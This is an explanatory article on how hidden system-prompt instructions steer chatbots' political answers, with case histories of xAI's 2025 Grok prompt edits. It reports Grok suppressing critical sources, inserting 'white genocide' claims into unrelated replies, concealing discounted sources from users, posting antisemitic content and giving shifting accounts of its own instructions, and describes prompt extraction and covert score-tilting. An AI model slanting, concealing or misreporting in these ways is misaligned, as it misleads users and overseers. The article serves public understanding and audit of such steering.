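# Developers steering chatbot answers on political topics through hidden instructions

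## What is a hidden instruction, and how can it change a chatbot's political answers?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary written language. The best-known ones (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok from xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI) run on large language models, systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Many people ask chatbots political questions, and the answers depend partly on text that the company places ahead of the user's message. This text, called the system prompt, tells the model how to behave. It may set a tone, give the date, rule out certain topics or say how to treat news reports.

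A hidden instruction is any instruction that shapes a chatbot's answer and that the user does not see. Political steering occurs when a developer or a state deliberately changes a chatbot so that its answers favour or suppress a political view. Slant is a wider term for any measurable political lean in the answers, whether or not anyone intended it.

### From question to answer

When someone asks a chatbot app "Should our city tax homes that stand empty?", the app combines the question with the system prompt, any earlier messages and often stored details about the user, and sends it all to the model. Several parties can write parts of the system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack in which the model's developer writes the base instructions, a company that builds a product on the model adds its own, and the user's message comes last and has the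 lowest priority. Most of the parties see only what they wrote themselves.

If the product has web search, text from the pages it finds is added to the rest of the model's input. The model then writes its answer in tokens, the units in which models process text and companies bill for it. A token is about a short word or part of one. An output filter, which is a separate program, may block or delete the answer after the model has begun to write it, and the user sees whatever remains. The model is only the weights, the numbers learned in training. The deployed system also includes the system prompt, search tools and filters.

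### Why one sentence can reach every answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives the standard formula for a single step:

$$P_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_t(w_t))}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_t(v))}$$

Here $w_t$ is the next token, $w_{<t}$ are the tokens already written, $\theta$ are the weights, and $x$ is all the text before the answer, including the system prompt. The model computes a score $z$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it and computes the scores again.

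Since $x$ appears at every step, a sentence added to the system prompt enters the calculation of every word in the answer. It also has an indirect effect, because each word chosen under its influence becomes part of $w_{<t}$. In an invented example, the words "The tax would" could be followed by "raise", with a score of 2.0, or "cost", with a score of 1.5. Ignoring all other words, "raise" has a 62 per cent chance of being chosen. If an added sentence changes the scores to 1.5 and 2.5, that chance drops to 27 per cent. Once "cost" is chosen, the rest of the sentence has to be about costs.

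Changing a hidden instruction leaves the model's weights as they were, so it requires no retraining. Someone edits the text, the servers load it, and the next conversation starts from the new version. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The change takes minutes if the company's procedures allow it.

The best first-hand record of how quickly developers can change a hidden instruction concerns flattery, not politics. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it fawn on users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage quickly. On the Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took around 24 hours. The software developer Willison (2025) posted on his blog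 a comparison of the prompts from before and after the fix, which another user had extracted. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. Willison also quoted an OpenAI employee who traced the problem to that system prompt, but the company's longer account, three days later, mostly blamed changes in training.

The effect of a single sentence on political answers varies a great deal. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, using system prompts that told them to answer from a "left" or a "right" position. Most models' answers barely changed, including GPT-4.1's, but those of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Gemma model changed markedly. Spelling out a position on nine topics in the system prompt made little difference. Sample questions with politically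 loaded answers, placed in the user's message, worked better. Because that test changed both the form and the location of the instruction, it is weak evidence that system prompts themselves have little effect. Most of the models in the system-prompt tests were also small, and yes-or-no answers cannot show a change of emphasis.

### The same question under two prompts

The empty-homes question illustrates the effect of emphasis. In this example, which is entirely invented, a web search returns four findings. The city's finance office expects the tax to raise 40 million a year. A university study found 15 per cent fewer empty homes in a comparable city after three years. In a survey by the landlords' association, three in ten members said they would put off repairs. The local paper estimates that running the tax will cost 6 million in the first year.

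With a system prompt that asks only for accurate answers with sources, the chatbot writes:

> The finance office expects the tax to raise 40 million a year, and the local paper estimates it will cost 6 million to run in the first year. A university study of a comparable city found 15 per cent fewer empty homes after three years. Landlords object, and three in ten told their association they would put off repairs.

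Now the developer adds one sentence: "Treat figures from public bodies and universities as biased." The chatbot writes:

> The tax would cost 6 million to run in the first year, according to the local paper, and three in ten landlords told their association they would put off repairs. City officials expect the tax to bring in money. One academic study reports a benefit elsewhere, though cities differ.

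Every sentence in both answers would pass a fact-check. But the answer given under the altered prompt puts the costs first, omits both figures in favour of the tax, and cautions the reader only about the university study. It gives no caution about the landlords' survey, whose respondents would pay the tax. A reader who sees only this answer has nothing to compare it with. Camargo makes the same point about regulation in general, where one account can stress consumer protection and accountability and another can stress compliance cost and administrative overhead, without either making a false statement.

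The added sentence doesn't mention a tax or a party. It would also tilt answers about schools or policing when public bodies and universities take the same side, and an instruction to distrust trade associations would tilt them the other way. Real chatbots have had instructions of this type. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that Grok's prompt in July 2025 included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

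A real model might not follow the instruction so closely. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories with the same content under different outlets' names, and several models consistently preferred some outlets. Simple prompts could change which Amazon sellers the models chose, but prompts to disregard their built-in preferences mostly failed.

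### Where a developer can intervene

The system prompt is one of five main places where a developer can change political answers.

| Place | Cost | Speed | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A new training run, the dearest option | Arrives with the next model | No text to extract; the lean sits in the weights |
| Post-training | Sample answers, ratings and computing time | Weeks or months to prepare, a day or two to release | No text to extract; perhaps a release note |
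| System prompt | A few more tokens per request | The next conversation after the servers load it | Text that users may extract or the company may publish |
| Search rules | Little to write; retrieved text adds tokens | The next search | The sources an answer cites, or never cites |
| Output filter | A second program that checks the answers | As soon as the operator switches it on | A refusal, or an answer that breaks off or vanishes |

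Post-training follows a model's first pass over text and trains it to give the answers its developer prefers. At OpenAI, the model first trains on examples of ideal responses. It then writes its own responses, the company scores them against reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals shape the result, so a developer who rewarded one side's framing would get a model that leans that way even without an instruction. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the model's first year and conceded that its release notes for the April update said too little.

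Adding a sentence to the system prompt costs almost nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, an extra sentence of 25 tokens costs $0.0002 each time the model processes it, or $200 for a million requests, and Anthropic's own cost is presumably lower. However, the sentence exists as text, so prompt extraction can expose it by getting the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Some prompts forbid disclosure, and for that reason Neumann and colleagues consider models' statements about their own prompts unreliable.

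Output filters are the least subtle tool. They can remove an answer, and users tend to notice a missing answer sooner than a slanted one. Camargo adds that software could instead adjust the scores $z$ while the model is writing, making favoured wordings more likely and others less so. This would leave no missing answer and no written instruction to find. Some companies already adjust word choice this way to watermark machine-written text, but Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider does it for political ends.

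### What the API leaves out

Programmers can bypass the consumer app and send requests to a model through an interface called the API. Researchers run many tests of political slant through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. By default, an API request does not include the consumer app's system prompt, and Anthropic states that updates to the prompt in its apps do not apply to the API. An API test therefore leaves out any instruction that is only in the app's prompt.

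Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the app between March and May 2026. They sent identical questions by both routes within seconds of each other, with personalisation off and web search off or discouraged. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The largest gap was on a test of flattery. The test uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each post with a version that reverses the roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided siding with the writer both times in 72.6 per cent of pairs through the API and in 44.2 per cent through the app.

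The team then added publicly circulating system prompts to its API requests. Answers varied more from run to run, much as in the app, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the app and API ran the same weights. None of their tests was about politics. Still, researchers should not assume that pasting a leaked prompt into the API reproduces the consumer product.

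Search widens the difference between the API and the app. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, counted 661 distinct websites that came up through Gemini's API and 376 through its app.

### Intended, authorised, published

Models can lean politically without anyone intending it. *MillStone* (2025) cites three earlier studies that gave models political quizzes, all of which found a broadly centre-left lean by United States standards. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models took the same side on 8 of 24 issues. It also found that changing the language of the question moved answers more than any other method tested, which suggests that some of the lean comes from the training text. Asking for balance may not remove it. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models gave much the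 same answers when told to be centrist as when told nothing, and their answers to individual propositions still put them on the libertarian left. This kind of lean is called inherited slant. Calling it political steering requires evidence of what people did, such as an edit, a memo or a legal order, because outputs alone do not reveal their cause.

A change to a hidden instruction affects what users read whether or not the company approved it. In May 2025 xAI attributed an episode with Grok to an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review of prompt changes. This explanation is xAI's own, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that the company did not say who was responsible. Approval matters for deciding whom to blame, but it does not show whether anyone intended the result. A lone employee can steer answers on purpose without approval,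 while OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o went through the company's normal approval even though no one wanted that result.

A system prompt published on a company's website is still hidden in the sense used here, because the person reading the chatbot's answer does not see it there. Publication does, however, let outsiders check it. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a July survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that xAI had published Grok's prompts but found no such disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek offered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so whoever hosts the model writes the prompt. Neither company disclosed the prompt used in its own service.

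Developers may also publish only some of their prompts. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. It uses unpublished versions in other chats, including all those that search the web. A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted an instruction that Willison could not find in the prompt history the company had made public.

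## What happened in the Grok prompt changes of February and May 2025?

xAI acknowledged twice in the first half of 2025 that someone had edited Grok's system prompt and changed its answers on a political subject. The February edit told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. After another edit in May, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about puppies and baseball. Musk founded xAI and controls X, the social network where users can question Grok by tagging it in a reply. He was also advising President Trump at the time. The February edit concerned Musk's own reputation, and the May edit concerned an opinion he had often posted. xAI did not name the person responsible in either case.

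### February: the instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the week of 17 February 2025, and Musk advertised it as "maximally truth-seeking". Users promptly tried it out on Musk himself. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) collected answers in which Grok named him as the biggest spreader of misinformation. xAI had already used the prompt for one political repair that week. When Grok put Trump first among people who deserved the death penalty, the company added a line that stopped it from commenting on such cases.

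By 23 February users had found another line, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok's "Think" setting displays its reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer. According to MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025), users found the instruction there after asking who spreads the most misinformation on X. Users also got Grok to output the line by asking about its prompt. VentureBeat credited screenshots of the instruction to Wyatt Walls (@lefthanddraft), an account that posts about AI and law. Walls also briefly got Grok to criticise both men despite the instruction.

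The line took away the sources that had led Grok to name Musk and Trump, but it did not tell Grok what to conclude about them. A reader who did not open the trace would have seen no sign that sources were missing.

Models can make up both reasoning traces and recited prompts, but Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed on X that the line was real. Nolan (2025) reported his explanation in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. He added that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI undid the change as soon as users pointed it out.

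Outsiders could check only the last part of this account. MacRumors found that by 25 February Grok appeared to mention Musk and Trump again when asked about misinformation. The rest comes only from Babuschkin, who was defending his employer. It is also unclear how the edit went live. Babuschkin described an employee who consulted nobody, while The Decoder reported that xAI's review process had missed the change before a larger update. Both can be true if the review was cursory. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review.

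Babuschkin also presented the episode as a success for openness. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", he wrote in a post quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread*, and added that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok. Some news reports therefore described the prompts as public. But The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this line only kept Grok from accidentally pasting its prompt into answers.

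That is a plausible reason for such a line, since a model with long instructions in its input may recite them unasked. But a company that wanted secrecy would write the same line, so we can't tell its purpose from the wording. What xAI published is better evidence, and it began posting Grok's prompts only in May. In February, "open" meant that a user who thought to ask, and asked in the right way, could get the text. xAI deserves some credit for confirming what users found instead of denying it.

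Grok's answers changed again after the repair. On 13 April The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X, and both replied that the biggest source was hard to identify. Rephrasing the question made no difference. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, and the outlet suspected that the company had retrained the model or adjusted its output probabilities. One outlet's tests are weak evidence for this suspicion, especially since new search results could also have changed the answers. When someone called for openness about these other ways of controlling answers, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

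### 14 May, from the edit to the clean-up

The May episode began in the week that the first group of Afrikaner refugees arrived in the United States. Afrikaners are a white minority in South Africa, descended largely from Dutch settlers. The group arrived on Monday 12 May, and Trump said they were escaping a genocide. The next day Musk shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, posted by an account that claimed each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that when users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses honour farmers of all races.

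At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time (6:15 a.m. Eastern) on Wednesday 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers on X. xAI gave the time in "PST", which is winter time and would literally mean an hour later, but news organisations took it to mean local time in California.

The off-topic replies started that morning, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document them, in a thread on X. When one user asked how many times the streaming service HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly and then, with no transition, added a paragraph on farm attacks in South Africa. Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that Grok did much the same when asked to explain a message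 from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite.

By the afternoon journalists were reproducing the behaviour. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) describes similar replies to several accounts. In Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, a reporter asked Grok "is this true?" under an old post with a picture of a puppy and received a paragraph of farm-murder statistics. The same question under a well-known joke about a household budget got an ordinary answer, as did a question about a magazine article, so the edit affected many replies but not all.

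The end of the episode is hard to time because xAI said when the prompt was changed but not when it was fixed. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that Grok had dropped the subject by Wednesday afternoon and that most of the offending posts were gone. Gizmodo's puppy reply had disappeared by 6:45 p.m. Eastern. These reports suggest that the edit was active for between six and twelve hours. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) also mentions screenshots from "the past few days" that its reporters could not verify. If any of those were genuine and older than Wednesday, xAI's account of a single edit would be incomplete.

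### Why users noticed within hours

The May replies were obviously abnormal, unlike the tilted answer in the empty-homes example. A person who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a paragraph on South African farm murders could tell something was wrong without knowing about South Africa or checking another chatbot. Grok also posts its replies publicly on X, so people could see and collect the replies others received.

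Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and got the same South African talking points as everyone else. Chatbot answers normally vary, she told the Associated Press in a report that Newsday (2025) carried, so near-identical points in reply to unrelated questions meant that someone had "hard-coded" them. That term is a little too strong, because a stored answer would have come back word for word. These replies made the same points in different words, which fits an added line in the system prompt.

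An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to catch, because only people who asked about the country would have seen its effects, and they would have read what looked like an opinion on a disputed subject. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* makes this point, arguing that the irrelevance of Grok's replies all but guaranteed that the edit would backfire on the company, and that later interventions may be subtler.

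The edit was also more reliable at making Grok raise the subject than at changing its position. Grok hedged in many replies, saying it was sceptical of "both narratives". In some it came closer to endorsing the claim, and under a picture of a grassy landscape it wrote that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted". But Gizmodo reported that when a user asked Grok that same Wednesday to revisit a fact-check it had given Musk in March, Grok again answered that no credible evidence supported him.

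### The claim about South Africa

"White genocide" is a far-right theory that white people, in this version South African farmers, are the victims of an organised campaign of extermination. There has never been good evidence for it. According to The Atlantic, some attackers have killed white farmers for racial reasons, but these killings are not a disproportionate share of murders in a country with very high violent crime. Nolan and Smith cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the vast majority are motivated by theft. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights group, which found white South Africans under-represented among murder victims. In February 2025 a South African court called the claims of genocide "clearly imagined" and "not real", as PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses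 it* (2025) reported. Farm attacks do happen, and some are brutal, so Grok could fill paragraphs with real events to support an unfounded conclusion.

### xAI's explanation

xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday 15 May, after more than a day in which it had not answered reporters. VentureBeat printed the text in full. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, xAI wrote, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This broke the company's internal policies and violated its "core values". xAI already had a code review for prompt changes, the check in which a colleague looks over an edit before it goes live, and whoever made this edit had got round it.

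The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and did so that same day. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

VentureBeat noted that xAI did not name anyone, say what the edit had changed or explain how it had passed the approval process. Many news reports nonetheless attributed the edit to a "rogue employee", a phrase that comes from a joking reply Grok posted under xAI's statement. CNN presented the phrase as the company's, but the statement does not contain it. xAI's promise to stop "employees" from bypassing review implies that an insider made the change, but the company did not give that person's position or motive. CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or dismissed the employee and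 received no answer.

Many people suspected Musk because he had posted on the subject the day before. Gizmodo worked out that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land with Trump's delegation, so the hour neither rules him out nor implicates him. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof, and suggested that staff who had watched Grok contradict Musk about the crosses might have wanted to please him. Nobody has produced evidence for either explanation.

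On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to published text. In the first week after Grok's prompts became public there, one user proposed that Grok should always regard claims of white genocide in South Africa as true. According to NZCity, developers came close to accepting the proposal.

### Why Grok's own account proves little

Grok gave conflicting answers when users and reporters asked what had happened to it. On Wednesday, its answer to CNBC was that someone appeared to have instructed it to discuss white genocide, and that the instruction probably reflected Musk's influence. By Thursday morning, its answer to CNBC was that no one had programmed it to endorse such theories. Also on Thursday, its answer to Nolan and Smith was that its creators at xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative. After xAI published its statement, Grok's answers attributed the change to the rogue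 employee. When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether that employee was Musk, Grok responded that this was highly doubtful.

These answers closely followed the public discussion. Grok can read posts on X, and in the Wednesday exchange it cited users' posts and press reports about its own behaviour. At least some of what it presented as knowledge of itself was a summary of what other people suspected.

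The most detailed version of the instruction came from Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist who pressed Grok until it produced what it called the exact text. The Independent's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot blames 'programming error' for Holocaust denial* (2025) printed this text, which required Grok to accept the narrative of white genocide as real, acknowledge the complexity of the issue, remain sceptical of mainstream accounts that dismiss it, and reflect this perspective in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

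The text is plausible because it would explain why Grok hedged and why it went off topic. Fragments of it also appeared in replies to people who had not asked about instructions. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in which Grok said, unprompted, that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". Grok probably would not have used that phrase unless its input contained something similar. But that input could have included other people's posts, and if Grok composed the text to explain its own visible behaviour, the text would fit that behaviour even if it were invented. Platformer advised readers not to trust the text, and xAI never confirmed the wording.

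Tufekci argued that someone had meant to write a narrow instruction for questions about racial violence in South Africa but got the opening words wrong, so that it applied to every query. The text, if genuine, does not fit that explanation well, because its author explicitly asked for the subject to come up in unrelated answers. If the text is not genuine, it is not evidence of what the author meant.

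The main facts can be established without relying on Grok's own statements. CNBC, Gizmodo and Golbeck each independently obtained the off-topic replies, and many users kept screenshots of posts that later disappeared. xAI then admitted that someone had changed the prompt on a political topic and bypassed review. This is enough to call the episode political steering. The exact instruction, its author and the reason it affected answers to unrelated questions remain unknown.

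### The Holocaust replies

On 15 May, after the South African replies had stopped, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok cited "mainstream sources" for a figure of about six million, but said it was sceptical of the number "without primary evidence" because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. A very large body of evidence supports the figure, including wartime records and population studies from before and after the war.

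According to Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok caps off a tumultuous May* (2025), Grok posted more than 24 hours later that the reply was due to a "programming error" of 14 May, when an unauthorised change had led it to question mainstream accounts. In another reply, quoted by Futurism, Grok defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". Sources disagree on whether xAI itself ever explained the matter. The newsletter article *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* attributes the programming-error explanation to the company, but other outlets quote it as Grok's own. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two events were connected.

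That explanation fits the timing poorly, because if xAI had restored the old prompt by Wednesday evening, the edit should have had no effect on Thursday. Part of the edit may have survived the repair. The Decoder thought the reply could be a side effect of the edit, since the text that Grok gave Tufekci also called for scepticism of mainstream narratives and for more primary data. The regular prompt could also have caused the reply. The version xAI published on Thursday included the line "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and a model that follows those lines too literally could produce the Holocaust reply without the rogue edit. Running the question under both prompts might have shown which one caused the reply, but xAI did not release the edited one. By Sunday 18 May Grok was giving the six-million figure without the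 doubts about manipulation, although some replies still referred to academic debate over exact numbers.

### The two edits compared

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether Musk and Trump spread misinformation | An alleged genocide of white South Africans |
| Effect on answers | Critical sources dropped out of relevant answers | The subject appeared in unrelated answers |
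| Author, according to xAI | An unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI | Not identified |
| Edit to discovery | Unknown; days at most if the edit came after Grok 3's release | Hours |
| Discovery to repair | About a day or less | Hours |
| Wording of the instruction | xAI confirmed it | xAI did not release it |
| Also undisclosed | When the edit went live; how it got past review | Motive; time of repair; how the edit got round review |

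xAI was more forthcoming about the wording in February, when users had already posted it, than in May, when it had the only reliable copy. The May statement was better on procedure: it gave a time for the edit and specific commitments.

The two explanations are somewhat at odds. In February Babuschkin wrote that "the system is working as it should", meaning that users had spotted a bad line and xAI had removed it. He did not announce any new control over who could edit the prompt. Three months later xAI said that someone had bypassed an "existing" review. xAI has not said whether it introduced that review between the two incidents or already had it in February, in which case an employee was able to ignore it then too.

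## How did Grok's answers move when its prompt was edited from July 2025 on?

In July 2025 xAI rewrote the political lines of Grok's system prompt several times in ten days. The company had begun publishing the prompt after the South African episode, so for the first time outsiders could compare each version with the answers Grok gave while it was in use. The New York Times later tested Grok with old versions of the prompt and found that by 11 July more than half of its answers to a set of political questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left.

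### From complaint to edit

In June a user on X asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. According to The New World, a British weekly, Grok stood by its answer when another user asked it to check Musk's objection, citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths, against 66 left-wing incidents. Grok's figures need checking, but The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* notes that several studies support the claim that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier.

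Musk wanted to change Grok's training as well as its prompt. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use to train Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found false claims among the replies, including that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

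xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt on Sunday 6 July, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. The first was to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The second was not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Neither instruction names a party or a policy. The May prompt already included a warning against deferring blindly to the media, but the new wording went further by having Grok presume bias before reading an article. According to the text Willison quoted, the instruction about the media ended with "No need to repeat this to the user", so a reader of Grok's answers would not normally learn that Grok had discounted some of its sources.

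Grok gave some strikingly partisan answers before these lines were public. *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025), a TechCrunch report of 6 July, quoted Grok as saying that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at major film studios and that critics link this to progressive content. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected other examples in *No, Grok, No*. In one, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Someone in the same thread said that the published prompts hadn't changed. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the new lines may have been in use before they were public. A change to the model or to its search sources could also explain the answers.

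### The antisemitic posts and xAI's apology

On 8 July Grok began praising Hitler. An account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, apparently set up to provoke people, had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". It named Adolf Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI suspended Grok's text replies, so for a while it could respond only with images. xAI also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to a report from The Verge reposted by TechYes.

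Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a longer explanation late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. It would therefore have ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July, roughly when Grok began to disown its earlier posts.

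xAI said that its engineers had run ablations, tests in which they take out parts of the instructions to see which parts cause a behaviour. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, xAI wrote, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused.

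The first of these lines is the one that Willison could not find in the published prompt history. If xAI's account is right, Grok was running on instructions outside the file that the company had published as its system prompt. Anyone watching that file on 7 July would have missed the change that xAI considers decisive. In its apology, xAI also did not blame any of the lines it had publicly added on 6 July. Some news reports treated the two sets of instructions as one. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) even repeated the "rogue employee" story from May, although this time xAI blamed a software update, not an individual.

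Some evidence supports xAI's explanation. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would do most harm in hostile threads on X, and Mowshowitz found no reports of similar behaviour in the private Grok app. But Ha's report about Hollywood appeared more than a day before the update, so the old instructions can't account for everything. Wyatt Walls, who had publicised the February instruction, pointed out that a larger edit two days before the Hitler posts had also deleted instructions to be cautious about X posts and search results. That deletion could also have had its greatest effect on X.

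Mowshowitz doubted that prompt wording alone could have caused Grok's Nazi posts. He was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also been retraining the model. Willison, who had first blamed the lines of 6 July, passed on a similar objection from the programmer Ian Bicking that if a small prompt edit can produce Nazi posts, the model's safety training was already weak. xAI named the lines it blamed but did not publish its ablations, which would have let others check how much each line contributed.

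The deleted line soon returned, and it had never been removed from Grok 4's prompt. xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, and the line was there when Willison extracted the prompt two days later. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised version that called for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" and extended the presumption of bias to X users. It also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on subjective political questions. According to The Decoder's account of the Times's findings, on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again permitted "politically incorrect" answers.

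### The New York Times replays the prompts

In September 2025 the New York Times published *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, which examined thousands of Grok's answers. The reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates and compared the answers.

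FlowingData (2025), a site about statistics and charts, quotes the newspaper's main result. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved left. At most six or seven of the 41 questions showed no clear shift.

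Other reports of the test differ. The Decoder wrote that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, while the Times reported a shift in those answers. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative* agrees with the Times and adds that the gap between economic and social answers grew. The Decoder also describes a rightward push that sped up on 11 July, while heise online reports that the first update after the Hitler posts moved answers sharply to the left. These probably refer to different edits. The 8 July version of Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and the 11 July version called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two. This fits a move to the left when xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and a move back to the right three days later.

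| Version | Change to the instructions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The prompt in use after the South African episode | Grok declined to say which side was more violent |
| 6 July | Presume media bias; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Grok named the left as more violent |
| 7 July, late evening | Old instructions return, according to xAI | Antisemitic posts on X |
| 8 July | "Politically incorrect" line removed | Answers moved left |
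| 11 July | Act more independently; do not "blindly trust" mainstream media | Answers moved right |
| 15 July | Earlier prompt with the "politically incorrect" line restored | No separate result reported |

Grok's answer to the question about political violence changed most clearly. With the May prompt, Grok said it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". The answer changed because the reporters had changed the instructions, not because of new data on violence since 2016.

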